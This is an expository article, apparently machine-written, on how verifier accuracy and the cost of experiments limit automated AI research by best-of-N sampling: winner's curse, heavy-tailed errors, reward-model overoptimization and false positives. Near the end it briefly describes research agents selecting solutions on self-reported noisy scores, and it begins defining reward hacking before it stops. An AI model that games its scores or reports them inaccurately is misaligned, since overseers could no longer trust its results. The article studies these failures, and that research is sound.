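# How the cost of testing ideas limits automated AI research by sampling and selection

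## Sampling ideas, checking them, and what each costs

In automated AI research, AI systems do the work of machine-learning researchers: they propose changes to a model, dataset or training method, run experiments to test them, and decide which to keep. A language model can write thousands of proposals with little compute, but most of them will not help. To learn which ones do, a researcher usually has to train a model with the change and compare it with a model trained without it, which takes far more compute than writing the proposal.

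Sampling and selection follows the same steps whether the product is a proof, a program or a training recipe. A generator, usually a language model, produces candidates. A verifier then scores each candidate, or accepts or rejects it. The verifier can be a proof checker, a test suite, a training run, a second model acting as judge or a human reviewer. The system keeps the candidates that score well or are accepted. In the simplest version, best-of-N, the generator draws N candidates independently and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

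More elaborate versions feed the results back into the generator. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) describes the full loop as generate, verify, accumulate, retrain. Accepted candidates go into an archive, and retraining on that archive changes the generator before it produces the next batch. The paper models the verifier with two probabilities, the chance that it accepts a valid candidate and the chance that it accepts an invalid one (a false positive).

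### Coverage and selection

Sampling more candidates helps only if at least one of them is good and the system can identify it. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one candidate is correct. Selection means picking out a correct candidate.

Coverage is the easier of the two to increase. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.01, that chance is 1% for one attempt, 63% for a hundred and over 99% for five hundred. Real problem sets mix easy problems with very hard ones, so coverage rises more slowly than the formula gives for the average p, but it keeps rising.

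Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, rises with the number of attempts. They used five sets of mathematics and coding problems and up to 10,000 attempts per problem. One set, SWE-bench Lite, consists of real issues from software projects on GitHub, and a proposed fix counts as successful if it passes the project's own tests. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct resolved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time resolved 43%. Coverage equalled delivered performance here because running the tests was enough to pick out a successful fix from the attempts.

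The results were very different for mathematical word problems. The experimenters had an answer key, but a system in use would not, so they tested three ways of choosing an answer without one: taking the most common answer, taking the answer rated highest by a reward model (a model trained to score responses), and taking a vote weighted by those ratings. On the MATH benchmark, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, from 82.9% to 98.44%. Over the same range, the accuracy of the chosen answers rose by less than one percentage point with every method, and the largest gain was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

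These models are old, but later work has mostly explained the pattern rather than overturned it. Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *When More Sampling Hurts* that a vote converges on the model's most common answer. Suppose the model gives the correct answer 10% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time. After fifty draws, the correct answer has almost certainly appeared, but the vote is more likely to be wrong than it was after five. On 500 MATH problems with 256 samples each from a small Llama model, they found that coverage was 88% while voting accuracy was 45% and barely changed after about 64 samples.

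A verifier that judges each solution on its merits can escape that ceiling. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) notes that a strong verifier can identify correct answers too rare to win a vote. The verifier can look for sound reasoning, which correct solutions often contain. When Brown and colleagues read 105 worked solutions that had reached the right answer on grade-school problems, they found the reasoning sound in over 90% of them.

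In one software experiment, the best selection method closed about half of the gap between picking a candidate at random and always picking a correct one when one existed. In *CodeMonkeys*, Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues (2025) generated ten candidate fixes per issue on a related benchmark. At least one was correct for 69.8% of issues, and a random pick would have resolved 45.8%. Their best method used tests written by the model to narrow the candidates to three, then had a model write further tests to choose among those. It resolved 57.4%.

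Coverage figures may also overstate the benefit of repeated sampling. Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025), in *Keep Guessing?*, conjectured that part of the gain comes from benchmarks whose answers cluster on a few common values, which a system could hit by listing likely guesses. They built a baseline that lists such guesses and compared it with repeated sampling.

Selection is even harder for research ideas. Voting helps little, because a thousand proposals for a better optimizer have no shared final answer to count, and the most frequent proposal may only be the most familiar one. One idea might also speed up training by 1% and another by 20%, so finding a candidate that works isn't enough. Selection depends on how each candidate is scored, and therefore on the kind of check that produces the score.

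### Proofs, programs and training runs

Formal mathematics has the best checks. A small program called the kernel can verify every step of a proof written in the language Lean. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function. He had made it with Anthropic's model Claude. Producing it took months of repeated, expert-guided work with the model, according to the Quanta Magazine report that Torres (2026) summarizes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

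Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one independent checker accepted the exported proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, or roughly 3.5 thread-hours. A second, separately written checker took 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 threads, or roughly 37 thread-hours. Compiling the library's 175,187 modules was a separate job, and Lean's own kernel, which runs on a single thread, was still checking the exported file when Sutherland posted these times. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct.

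Even this kind of check needs some human work. Lean's syntax is flexible enough that an author can redefine the natural numbers and then "prove" something that only looks like a famous theorem. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* therefore requires an expert to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim, unless the result is already stated in Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib. (The Riemann hypothesis was already stated there, and specialists had vetted the wording.) The checkers can also have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a short spike in bug discoveries in 2026, when AI models became good at finding flaws in Lean's kernel and in other checkers.

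The remedy was to add more checks, using several programs written by different people, including two formally proven never to accept a false result. Each extra check takes so little effort that the community could reduce the remaining doubt almost as far as it liked.

A program's unit tests also take little compute to run, but they establish less. They run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones, so they don't check the code on any other inputs. They also sometimes pass incorrect code and sometimes fail correct code. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had test suites that gave inconsistent results on the same fix. In a set of programming-contest problems, 35 of the 122 they could examine had tests that failed solutions the dataset listed as correct.

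False positives do more damage than false negatives, as Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. If a verifier wrongly rejects a good candidate, the generator can usually produce another. If it wrongly accepts a bad one, the search stops, and more sampling does not make the acceptance more trustworthy. Wrong rejections are tolerable when checks are quick, but losing a good idea to a bad measurement is a real loss when each check takes a day on a cluster.

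Training runs are slow checks that need a lot of computing power, even when the model is small. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026), language models proposed improvements to the training of a 124-million-parameter language model, which is tiny by current standards. An automated system turned each proposal into code, trained the model with it for a fixed 25 minutes, and scored the idea by the resulting loss (the model's prediction error on held-out text). Each check took longer than the faster check of the Riemann proof and needed GPUs rather than ordinary processors. The search covered 800 ideas, or up to about 333 hours of training.

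The run also gives weaker evidence than a checked proof, which establishes that a theorem holds everywhere. Two runs of the same recipe from different random starting points end at slightly different losses, so a small improvement may be luck. A more serious problem is that the run measures how an idea performs in a small model after 25 minutes, while the developer of a large model wants to know how it performs in the large one. An idea's true value is how much it would help where it is meant to be used, in this case the large model.

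A developer also cannot skip the run and judge the proposals by reading them. Si and colleagues cite earlier expert reviews in which ideas from language models often looked convincing but proved ineffective when human researchers carried them out.

The Riemann proof took months to produce and minutes to check, but in machine learning the check is the slow part. An idea for a training method may take a minute to write down, and a faithful test of it can occupy a large cluster for weeks.

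### Inference compute and experimental compute

The loop uses computing power in two ways. Inference compute is used to run a model that thinks, proposes or judges, and it can go toward more candidates, longer thought about each one, or a model's opinion of them. Experimental compute is used for the training and evaluation runs that test ideas, and it provides measurements. The same chips can often supply both. A search for formal proofs uses almost entirely inference compute, and software engineering comes close. In the *CodeMonkeys* system, generating tests and fixes took 79% of the spending on models, and selection took 5.8%.

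An AI system can spend either kind in parallel or in series. For inference, Ehrlich and colleagues use "parallel scaling" to mean making more separate attempts and "serial scaling" to mean working longer on one attempt, revising as results come in. In their tests, different mixes with similar total cost tended to reach similar coverage. The mixes were still not interchangeable, because a system can select among many short attempts but has nothing to select from if it makes a single long one.

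With experiments, the trade-off involves elapsed time. The training search just described ran ten rounds of 80 ideas, with the ideas in each round tested in parallel and the rounds run one after another. With enough GPUs to run all 80 at once, ten rounds of 25 minutes take a little over four hours of training time. With hardware for one run at a time, the same search would take two weeks. More hardware cannot reduce the time below four hours without cutting rounds, and the rounds are useful because the generator can build on results from earlier rounds but not on those from the same round.

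The coverage figures also show why an automated researcher should be judged by the average true value of the ideas it adopts, rather than by the best idea it proposes. Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated a correct answer to over 98% of the MATH problems, but the answer selected was correct for only about 41%. Similarly, a research system that proposes one excellent idea among a thousand but adopts a mediocre one has produced a mediocre result. In symbols, if candidate i has true value Vᵢ and the verifier gives it score Sᵢ, a best-of-N system adopts the candidate with the largest S. The system's quality is the expected V of that candidate, and the largest V among all the candidates is only an upper bound on the value of the one it adopts.

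Suppose inference compute becomes nearly free but experimental compute does not. The system can then generate as many ideas as it likes and reason about each at length, but it can test only a few. How much better the chosen ideas get depends on how closely the cheap score tracks true value and on how many experiments the budget allows. Picking the top scorer out of a million ideas is no better than picking at random if the score is unrelated to true value, while a perfect score would identify the best idea the generator can produce in a million tries. Real scores lie somewhere between these extremes.

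## How much selection gains from an imperfect score

The value of the idea a best-of-N system adopts depends on how much the candidates differ in true value, how many there are, and how strongly the verifier's scores correlate with the true values. This last quantity, the verifier correlation ρ (rho), is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for a useless one. If scores and true values both follow bell curves, a short formula gives the expected gain.

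### The formula

Suppose the true values of a generator's ideas follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Rescale the verifier's scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose that they are jointly normal with the true values and correlate with them at ρ. The true value V of an idea with score S is then

V = μ + ρσS + σ√(1 − ρ²)·E

Here E is a standard normal quantity independent of S. It stands for everything about the idea's value that the verifier misses.

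Best-of-N picks the idea with the largest S and takes no account of E, so the winner's E averages zero, just as it would for an idea picked at random. The winner's S is the largest of N independent standard normal draws. If m(N) is the expected value of that largest draw, the winner beats the average idea by

expected gain = ρ · σ · m(N)

| Candidates N | m(N) | √(2 ln N) | Gain at ρ = 0.36 | Gain at ρ = 0.70 |
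|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 0.55σ | 1.08σ |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 0.90σ | 1.76σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 1.17σ | 2.27σ |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 | 1.39σ | 2.70σ |

The two correlations are for the weakest and strongest of five language models in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026). A perfect verifier would gain σ·m(N), the average lead of the best idea in the pool. As Bansal and colleagues note, a verifier with correlation ρ therefore captures a fraction ρ of that gain, however large the pool.

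The third column shows that the gain from adding candidates shrinks as the pool grows. Going from 10 candidates to 100 adds 0.97 to m(N), the next tenfold increase adds 0.73, and the one after that adds 0.61. This slow growth follows from an upper bound on m(N). For any t > 0, exp(t × largest draw) is at most the sum of exp(t × draw) over all N draws, and that sum has expected value N·exp(t²/2). Taking logarithms gives m(N) ≤ (ln N)/t + t/2. Setting t = √(2 ln N) makes the bound as tight as possible and gives m(N) ≤ √(2 ln N). This bound is 39% too high for ten candidates and 11% too high for ten thousand, and the percentage error approaches zero as N grows.

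Accuracy has no such diminishing return, because ρ multiplies the whole gain. A verifier with ρ = 0.36 choosing among 1,000 ideas gains 0.36 × 3.24, or about 1.17σ. A verifier with ρ = 0.70 reaches the same gain with 13 ideas, since m(13) is 1.67. The weaker verifier therefore needs 77 times as many ideas, and this ratio grows with the target gain. The weaker verifier would need about a million ideas to match what the stronger one gains from 100.

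The gain is relative to the average idea, which may well be harmful. If the average idea's effect were 1.5σ below zero, only about 7% of ideas would help. Selection would then need nearly 40,000 candidates with the ρ = 0.36 verifier before the selected idea helped on average, compared with about 40 with the ρ = 0.70 verifier.

The formula is based on independent draws and a ρ that stays the same as the pool grows, and either assumption could fail in practice. A generator that keeps rephrasing the same proposals supplies fewer than N distinct candidates, so the formula overstates the gain. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, found that a model checked its own answers to reasoning problems more accurately when it had sampled more of them, partly because comparing answers helps to locate errors. They also found that leading models were remarkably weak at verification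 without such help. If accuracy also rises with pool size for research proposals, larger pools are worth somewhat more than the table shows.

### Accuracy and throughput in drug discovery

Drug companies have already seen a huge increase in the number of candidates they could test. Combinatorial chemistry increased the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold through the 1980s and 1990s. Automated screening later cut the cost of testing a library of compounds tenfold. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010.

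Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, try to explain this with the same normal model. Their verifier is a laboratory test or an animal model of a disease, their true value is an outcome such as success in patients, and they call ρ predictive validity. They ask what share of the molecules that score above a cutoff on the test would also exceed a high threshold on the real outcome. Over much of the range they examined, raising ρ by 0.1 improved that share more than testing ten times as many molecules did, and in some cases it could offset a hundredfold difference in the number tested. At very low ρ, testing several orders of magnitude more molecules hardly helped.

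The formula for average gain behaves similarly, except when ρ is already high. Raising ρ from 0.4 to 0.5 increases the gain by 25%, while going from 1,000 candidates to 10,000 increases it by 19%. Raising ρ from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the gain by 50%, as much as going from 1,000 candidates to a million. But raising ρ from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 12.5%, so once a verifier is very good, a tenfold larger pool helps more than another 0.1 of ρ.

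Several weak tests are a poor substitute for one good test. In one of Scannell and Bosley's calculations, a single test with ρ = 0.9 found one real success for every 14 molecules screened. Three tests in a row, all correlated at 0.6 with the outcome and with each other, found one for every 70, and a smaller share of the molecules that passed were real successes. A second test can even make selection worse if it mostly repeats the first and predicts the real outcome poorly.

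Their account of the history is more speculative. They suggest that the most accurate disease models led to cures and so fell out of use, leaving researchers to work on diseases whose models predict badly. There are other explanations for the rising cost, and the arithmetic does not depend on this one. They also repeated the analysis with non-normal distributions and usually got similar results.

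They think managers neglected accuracy partly because throughput is easy to count, while the predictive validity of a new test is an educated guess at best. Nobody can give thousands of untested molecules to patients to measure it. Machine-learning researchers, however, can run the full experiment on a random sample of ideas and compute ρ directly, at least at scales where they can afford the runs.

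### The winner's curse

Picking the highest score also picks out luck. Suppose each score is the idea's true value plus an independent normal error with variance τ². The squared correlation is then

ρ² = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

The share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between ideas is also, on average, the share of any one candidate's apparent lead that is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive this result in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* for a reward model whose score equals the true reward plus noise. Selecting for high scores favours both high true reward and favourable noise, in proportion to their variances. Economists call this effect the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be whoever overestimated the prize the most.

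The score can greatly overstate the winner's lead. At ρ = 0.36, the top-scoring of 1,000 ideas appears to be 9σ better than average but is really 1.17σ better, so only 13% of its apparent lead is real. At ρ = 0.70, its apparent lead is 4.6σ, of which 2.27σ, or 49%, is real.

Suppose a researcher tests 100 training ideas with one run each. The ideas' true effects on the model's loss have a standard deviation of 0.01, and the random starting point of each run adds noise of the same size, so half of the variance in the results is noise. The best run will beat the average by about 0.035, but the idea behind it is only about 0.018 better than the average idea. A researcher who reports the 0.035 would claim roughly twice the true effect, even though the run was measured correctly.

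Running the winner again from a new starting point gives, on average, the idea's real effect in that setting, because selection had no influence on the second run's noise. But repetition can't remove errors that every run shares. If an idea helps small models and hurts large ones, ten more small runs will measure the benefit more precisely but won't show the harm to large models.

Multiplying every lead by ρ² corrects the estimates but leaves the ranking unchanged if all the checks were equally noisy. If some checks were noisier than others, the correction shrinks the noisier leads more, which can change the ranking. An idea with a moderate lead over five runs may be a better choice than one with a much larger lead in a single run. The ρ² rule also assumes that the score is a raw measurement. A forecaster who has already pulled extreme guesses towards the average will overstate the winner's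 lead by less.

### Errors with heavy tails

Under the normal model, selection never reaches a ceiling. As long as ρ is above zero, a larger pool gives a better expected winner, and only the slow growth of m(N) limits the gain. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more general version. If a score is true value plus an independent error whose tail falls off fast enough, as a normal tail does, and true value has no upper limit, then demanding ever higher scores yields ever higher true value. (Real ideas do have an upper limit, since no change to a training method can reduce a model's loss below zero, so the result can't hold at the far extreme.)

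Rare large errors can make selecting from a larger pool worse than selecting from a smaller one. Suppose that, for the verifier with ρ = 0.70, one idea in a thousand hides a fault, such as a bug that leaks test data into training, which adds 10σ to its score and nothing to its true value. The expected gain is 1.07σ with ten candidates and 1.59σ with a hundred, but only about 0.96σ with a thousand, because a pool of that size has a 63% chance of containing at least one faulty idea, and a faulty idea is then selected. Yet the faults lower the correlation across all ideas only from 0.70 to 0.68, and a trial on a hundred ideas would most likely include no faulty one.

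A distribution is heavy-tailed when the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. When two independent heavy-tailed quantities have a very large sum, usually one of them is enormous and the other is ordinary. Kwa and colleagues use this property to prove that when the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true value, candidates with extreme scores are, in the limit, no better on average than candidates picked at random. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

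They also simulated best-of-N for pools of up to 65,536 candidates. In nearly every case, the standard deviation of the true values was twice that of the errors, which corresponds to ρ of about 0.89, excellent by the table's standards. With normal errors, the winner's true value rose steadily with N. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, it peaked at around 100 to 1,000 candidates and then fell in five of six combinations, and in the sixth it peaked much later. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, selection never produced any gain.

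So a high correlation across typical candidates doesn't guarantee that selection works among the top few, which are the only ones best-of-N uses.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) bounds how much best-of-N can raise the expected reward when the reward's tails fall at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to scale, for some positive θ. The normal distribution (θ = 2) and many heavier-tailed ones meet this condition. The increase is at most of order (ln N)^(1/θ), so a finite number of draws limits how far errors can inflate the winner's score. This rules out the most severe failures, but it does not show that true value keeps rising as N grows, and several of the distributions in the simulation have tails too heavy for the result to apply.

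Heavy tails can also help. If a few ideas are worth far more than all the others and the verifier's errors stay modest, the highest scores will mostly belong to real breakthroughs, and selecting from a large pool will gain more than the table suggests. This depends on whether the ideas' values or the verifier's errors have the heavier tail, which a researcher can't tell from ρ.

### Overoptimization in practice

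Experiments on reward models showed the rise and fall before most of this theory existed. Gao and colleagues let a large reward model stand in for human judgment and trained smaller ones, the proxies, on its preferences. They could then select responses by a proxy's score and read off the large model's score, which they called the gold score, for as many candidates as they liked. The gold score of the winner followed the curve

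gold score = d(α − βd), with d = √(ln N − (N − 1)/N)

For large N, d is close to √(ln N − 1), so the first term grows at about the rate the normal formula predicts. The second term subtracts an amount that grows like ln N and eventually outweighs the first. The curve was chosen after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, then tested on up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores.

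Independent normal noise can't explain the decline, because it only makes the curve less steep. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to strong selection reaching responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, where the proxy's scores stop tracking quality. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers tend to be better, then give its highest scores to answers far longer than anyone would want. A model trained on the results of ordinary experiments to judge research ideas could similarly misjudge the strangest proposals in a very large pool.

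Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, so they suspect that the errors depend on true value. Such dependence can stop selection from working even when errors are normally distributed and average zero. In one of their examples, candidates within one standard deviation of the average get noisy scores and all others get exact ones. Almost all the highest scores then go to mediocre candidates with lucky errors, and the winner's true value stops rising.

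*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) works out the worst case for best-of-N when only the reward model's average error is known. Here ε² is the average squared error over the generator's responses. The paper's upper limit on how far best-of-N falls short of a good comparison policy has two parts. One shrinks roughly as 1/N, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good response. The other grows as √(N·ε²), because an average squared error of ε² allows an error of size √N·ε on one response in N, and best-of-N tends to select that response. The paper proves that such cases exist, so without further assumptions about the errors, sampling beyond some pool size may do harm.

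At a fixed pool size, the choice of verifier can determine whether selection raises or lowers accuracy. In one set of experiments, the small language model Phi-3-Mini answered grade-school mathematics problems, and each of four reward models chose among 8,192 responses per problem. Compared with Phi-3-Mini's ordinary answers, selection lowered accuracy by 5.6% with the weakest reward model and raised it by 13.1% with the largest.

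Better selection rules can prevent some of the harm. Huang and colleagues propose one that sets a threshold and picks at random among the responses that score above it, favoring higher scores, so that a response with an extreme score isn't certain to be chosen. The rule's guaranteed performance does not get worse as N grows. With the weakest reward model, it turned the 5.6% loss into a gain of 0.9%, about the size of the margin of error. With the better reward models, it did about as well as best-of-N. They also prove that any selection rule, however much computing power it uses, falls short in some cases by at least an amount proportional to ε, since it cannot supply information that the scores lack.

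More training data can supply some of that information, though with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study verifiers that learn from M comparisons between pairs of responses. In their model, the gain from selection can't exceed

σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

K measures how far selection moves the output away from what the generator normally produces, and for best-of-N the usual estimate is about ln N − 1. The fraction p is the chance that a given response is relevant to the task at hand. Once K passes the second term, drawing more candidates can't raise the limit. The reason is that the comparisons carry no information about responses that never appeared in them, so the best choice available is the best of the relevant responses among the 2M or fewer that did. (The model treats the values of different responses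 as unrelated, whereas a trained verifier can generalize from one to another.)

A test of the prediction used trained reward models that do generalize as verifiers, with up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. The highest true reward achieved at any pool size grew with the number of comparisons, M, roughly in proportion to √(ln M). This fitted far better than growth in proportion to M or √M, although ln M fitted almost equally well for the smallest verifier. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(ln M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6. Giving a verifier more data of the same kind therefore improves selection about as slowly as giving it more candidates.

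## Bad ideas that pass the check

Many verifiers accept or reject an idea instead of scoring it. A program passes or fails its tests, and a team that tries a change to its training method either adopts the change or drops it. The quality of the outcome then depends on the share of accepted ideas that are good.

Let p be the share of candidate ideas that are good. Let TPR, the true-positive rate, be the chance that the verifier accepts a good idea, and let FPR, the false-positive rate, be the chance that it accepts a bad one. Then

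share of accepted ideas that are good = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

Suppose that 1% of a generator's ideas are good, and that the verifier accepts 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 ideas, the verifier accepts 90 of the 100 good ones and 495 of the 9,900 bad ones. Only 90 of the 585 accepted ideas, or about 15%, are good. The verifier judges about 95% of all the ideas correctly, but most of the ideas it accepts are bad because the generator produces so many more bad ideas than good ones.

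| Change to the example | Share of accepted ideas that are good |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| Ten times as many ideas | 15% |
| Verifier accepts every good idea | 17% |
| Twice as many of the ideas are good | 27% |
| Verifier accepts half as many bad ideas | 27% |
| Second, independent check of the same quality | 77% |

Drawing more ideas adds good and bad ones in the same proportion. With 100,000 ideas, the verifier accepts 5,850, of which 900 are good. A system that stops at the first accepted idea has a 15% chance of stopping at a good one, however many ideas it is allowed to draw.

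A second check helps so much because each independent check multiplies the odds that an accepted idea is good by TPR/FPR, which is 18 here. The odds rise from 1 to 99 before any check to 18 to 99 after one and 324 to 99 after two. But two checks together reject 19 of the 100 good ideas, while one check rejects 10.

The checks are independent if a bad idea that passed once is no more likely than any other bad idea to pass again. If a check repeats the same computation on the same data, the same 495 bad ideas pass again, and the share of good ideas hardly changes.

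### False positives in programming

Stroebl and colleagues measured false positives in code. HumanEval is a set of short programming tasks, each with a few unit tests, and HumanEval+ adds many more tests to the same tasks. The researchers used the original tests as the verifier and treated the extended tests as the truth, so a false positive was a program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per task.

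The less accurate a model was on a single attempt, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. The formula predicts some of this. If a verifier accepts every correct program and 10% of incorrect ones, about 1% of the accepted programs will be wrong for a model that is right 90% of the time, and about 19% for a model that is right 30% of the time.

Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models also understand the tasks less well, and so write fragile programs that happen to pass tests that cover few cases. In one task, the program had to return the positive numbers in a list. One solution wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor original tests.

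Because of these errors, if a model keeps sampling until a program passes, its accuracy can't exceed the share of its passing programs that are correct. If a stronger model is more accurate than that on its first attempt, the weaker model can't catch up with any amount of inference compute. Several of the tested models couldn't match GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy for this reason.

They also asked how many attempts a model should make if wrong programs do harm. A correct accepted program earned 1 point, an incorrect one lost points, and a task where no program passed scored 0. Computing was treated as free. With a penalty of 4 points, the best policy for all four Llama and Code Llama models was to stop after at most five attempts, and with a high enough penalty it was best to make none.

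Free attempts can do harm because tasks differ in difficulty. Every attempt at a given task has the same chance of producing a false positive, but a model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts. Later attempts therefore go almost entirely to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. Suppose each attempt at a hard task has a 1% chance of solving it and a 5% chance of producing a wrong program that passes. Five out of six accepted programs will be wrong. Even with a penalty of only 1 point, each acceptance then loses two-thirds of a point on average, so the model does better to give up.

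Many attempts were worthwhile for the Code Llama and Command models when the penalty was low, because their false-positive rate rose only slowly with more attempts. All the models are also old now, and a model that rarely makes mistakes has a high ceiling on its accuracy. But machine-learning research is more like the hard tasks than the easy ones, because most proposed improvements fail.

### When good ideas get rarer

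Researchers tend to find a field's easy improvements early, so the share of new ideas that are good falls as the work goes on. In their NOVA model of the discovery loop, Avestimehr and colleagues work out what this requires of the verifier. Let M be the chance that a generated candidate is valid and not yet in the archive, and let U be the chance that it is invalid. (The remaining candidates repeat earlier finds.) If the verifier has true-positive rate r and false-positive rate δ, a batch of N candidates adds about N·r·M new valid results to the archive and N·δ·U invalid ones. To keep the invalid share of these additions at or below f, the verifier needs

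δ ≤ r·M·f / (U·(1 − f))

The tolerable false-positive rate is proportional to M, so it falls towards zero as new valid ideas run out. Suppose that r is 90%, U is 99%, and a researcher is satisfied if at least half of the additions are valid. The verifier can then accept up to 0.9% of invalid candidates when M is 1%, but only 0.09% when M is 0.1%. If its false-positive rate is still 5% when M is 0.1%, fewer than 2% of the additions are valid.

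Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap. A proof checker largely avoids it because its false-positive rate is close to zero. Training runs don't, and they may become less reliable checks over time because the remaining improvements are often smaller. To detect them, a researcher has to count smaller differences in loss as improvements, and noise produces small differences more often than large ones.

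When the generator learns to avoid invalid ideas, U falls and the requirement becomes easier to meet. But if a bad idea enters the archive, retraining on it may make the generator produce more ideas like it. Keeping the generator close to a fixed starting distribution limits this effect, but the bad idea stays in the archive.

### When the verifier steers the search

The calculations so far apply the verifier only to finished candidates. Most automated research systems also use its scores to decide which candidates to develop further, so an early error can affect everything that follows.

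*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared guided search with plain sampling on mathematics problems, using two 7-billion-parameter models. In guided search, the generator wrote solutions one step at a time, and after each step a trained verifier ranked the partial solutions and kept the best. With one finished solution per problem, guided search did better than plain sampling, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. With 32 solutions per problem, it did worse by roughly 5 to 30 points, depending on the benchmark and type of verifier.

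With one type of verifier, 77% to 89% of the failures occurred because the verifier discarded every partial solution the generator had written that could have led to the right answer. Wrong rejections are harmful in guided search because each one also removes every solution that would have built on the discarded step.

The deficit was larger on harder problems. With the same type of verifier, it was 24 points on the hardest level of one benchmark, and 33 points when the training data excluded that level. New research ideas are likely to be both hard to judge and unlike the verifier's training data. However, the comparison favors plain sampling because it measured coverage, which counts a problem as solved if any of the 32 solutions is correct. A real system would still have to pick out the correct one.

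Guiding a search by a noisy score also gives lucky candidates more chances to survive. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues studied this in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (2025), using MLE-bench, a benchmark built from past competitions on the website Kaggle. An agent has 24 hours to write and train models for a competition. It can check them on a validation set, but its final result depends on a hidden test set. One agent's validation results kept improving throughout the 24 hours, while its test results levelled off and then fell slightly.

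To see how much the validation scores were costing, Toledo and colleagues let the agents search as usual and then changed only the choice of the final solution. Choosing the one with the best test score instead of the best validation score increased the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. For two of the agents, using test scores throughout the search gave no further benefit. Their searches had already produced better solutions, and the validation score had failed to pick them out. (Some of this gain is the winner's curse, since the same test scores did both the choosing and the grading.)

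Toledo and colleagues attributed the gap to overfitting, meaning that the agents had adapted their solutions to quirks of the validation data. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a later study by many of the same researchers, points to noise instead. It notes that agents in the earlier setup chose their own validation data and reported their own scores, so a solution could be selected because of a lucky split of the data or a bug.

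When a new agent reported its own scores, it ranked on average at the 57th percentile of human competitors after 24 hours and at the 56th after 72. When a separate program scored every solution on the same hidden data, the agent reached the 72nd percentile after 24 hours and the 76th after 72. Choosing the final solution with the data that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it with fresh data, which suggests that the agent had not overfitted to the search data. The researchers caution that overfitting could still become a problem as agents get more compute.

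In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) also found little overfitting in ordinary use. Their Claude-based agents worked on eight datasets for up to several hundred rounds each. The validation scores stayed close to the scores on data the agents never saw.

A standard statistical bound helps to explain this. Suppose that validation feedback can lead a search to at most K different models. For a measure such as accuracy, which lies between 0 and 1, the validation result and the true result then differ by at most

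√(ln(2K/c) / 2n)

for all K models at once, with probability at least 1 − c, where n is the number of validation examples. Because K appears only inside a logarithm, reusing a validation set does damage slowly. Bertran and colleagues applied a version of the bound to agents that learned only whether each new model had beaten the previous best. With 5,000 validation examples and 50 attempts, the guaranteed margin is 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh to set a new best.

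Agents with this limited feedback did at least as well on unseen data as agents that saw full scores. But a guarantee of 2.4 points is too loose to confirm a half-point improvement, which may be all a good research idea yields.

In these experiments, then, noisy and inconsistent evaluation did more damage than overfitting, and a fixed, hidden evaluation removed much of it.

### Reward hacking

Repeating an experiment usually exposes a lucky result, but reward hacking can pass the same check every time. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that breaks the task's rules or doesn't serve its purpose.

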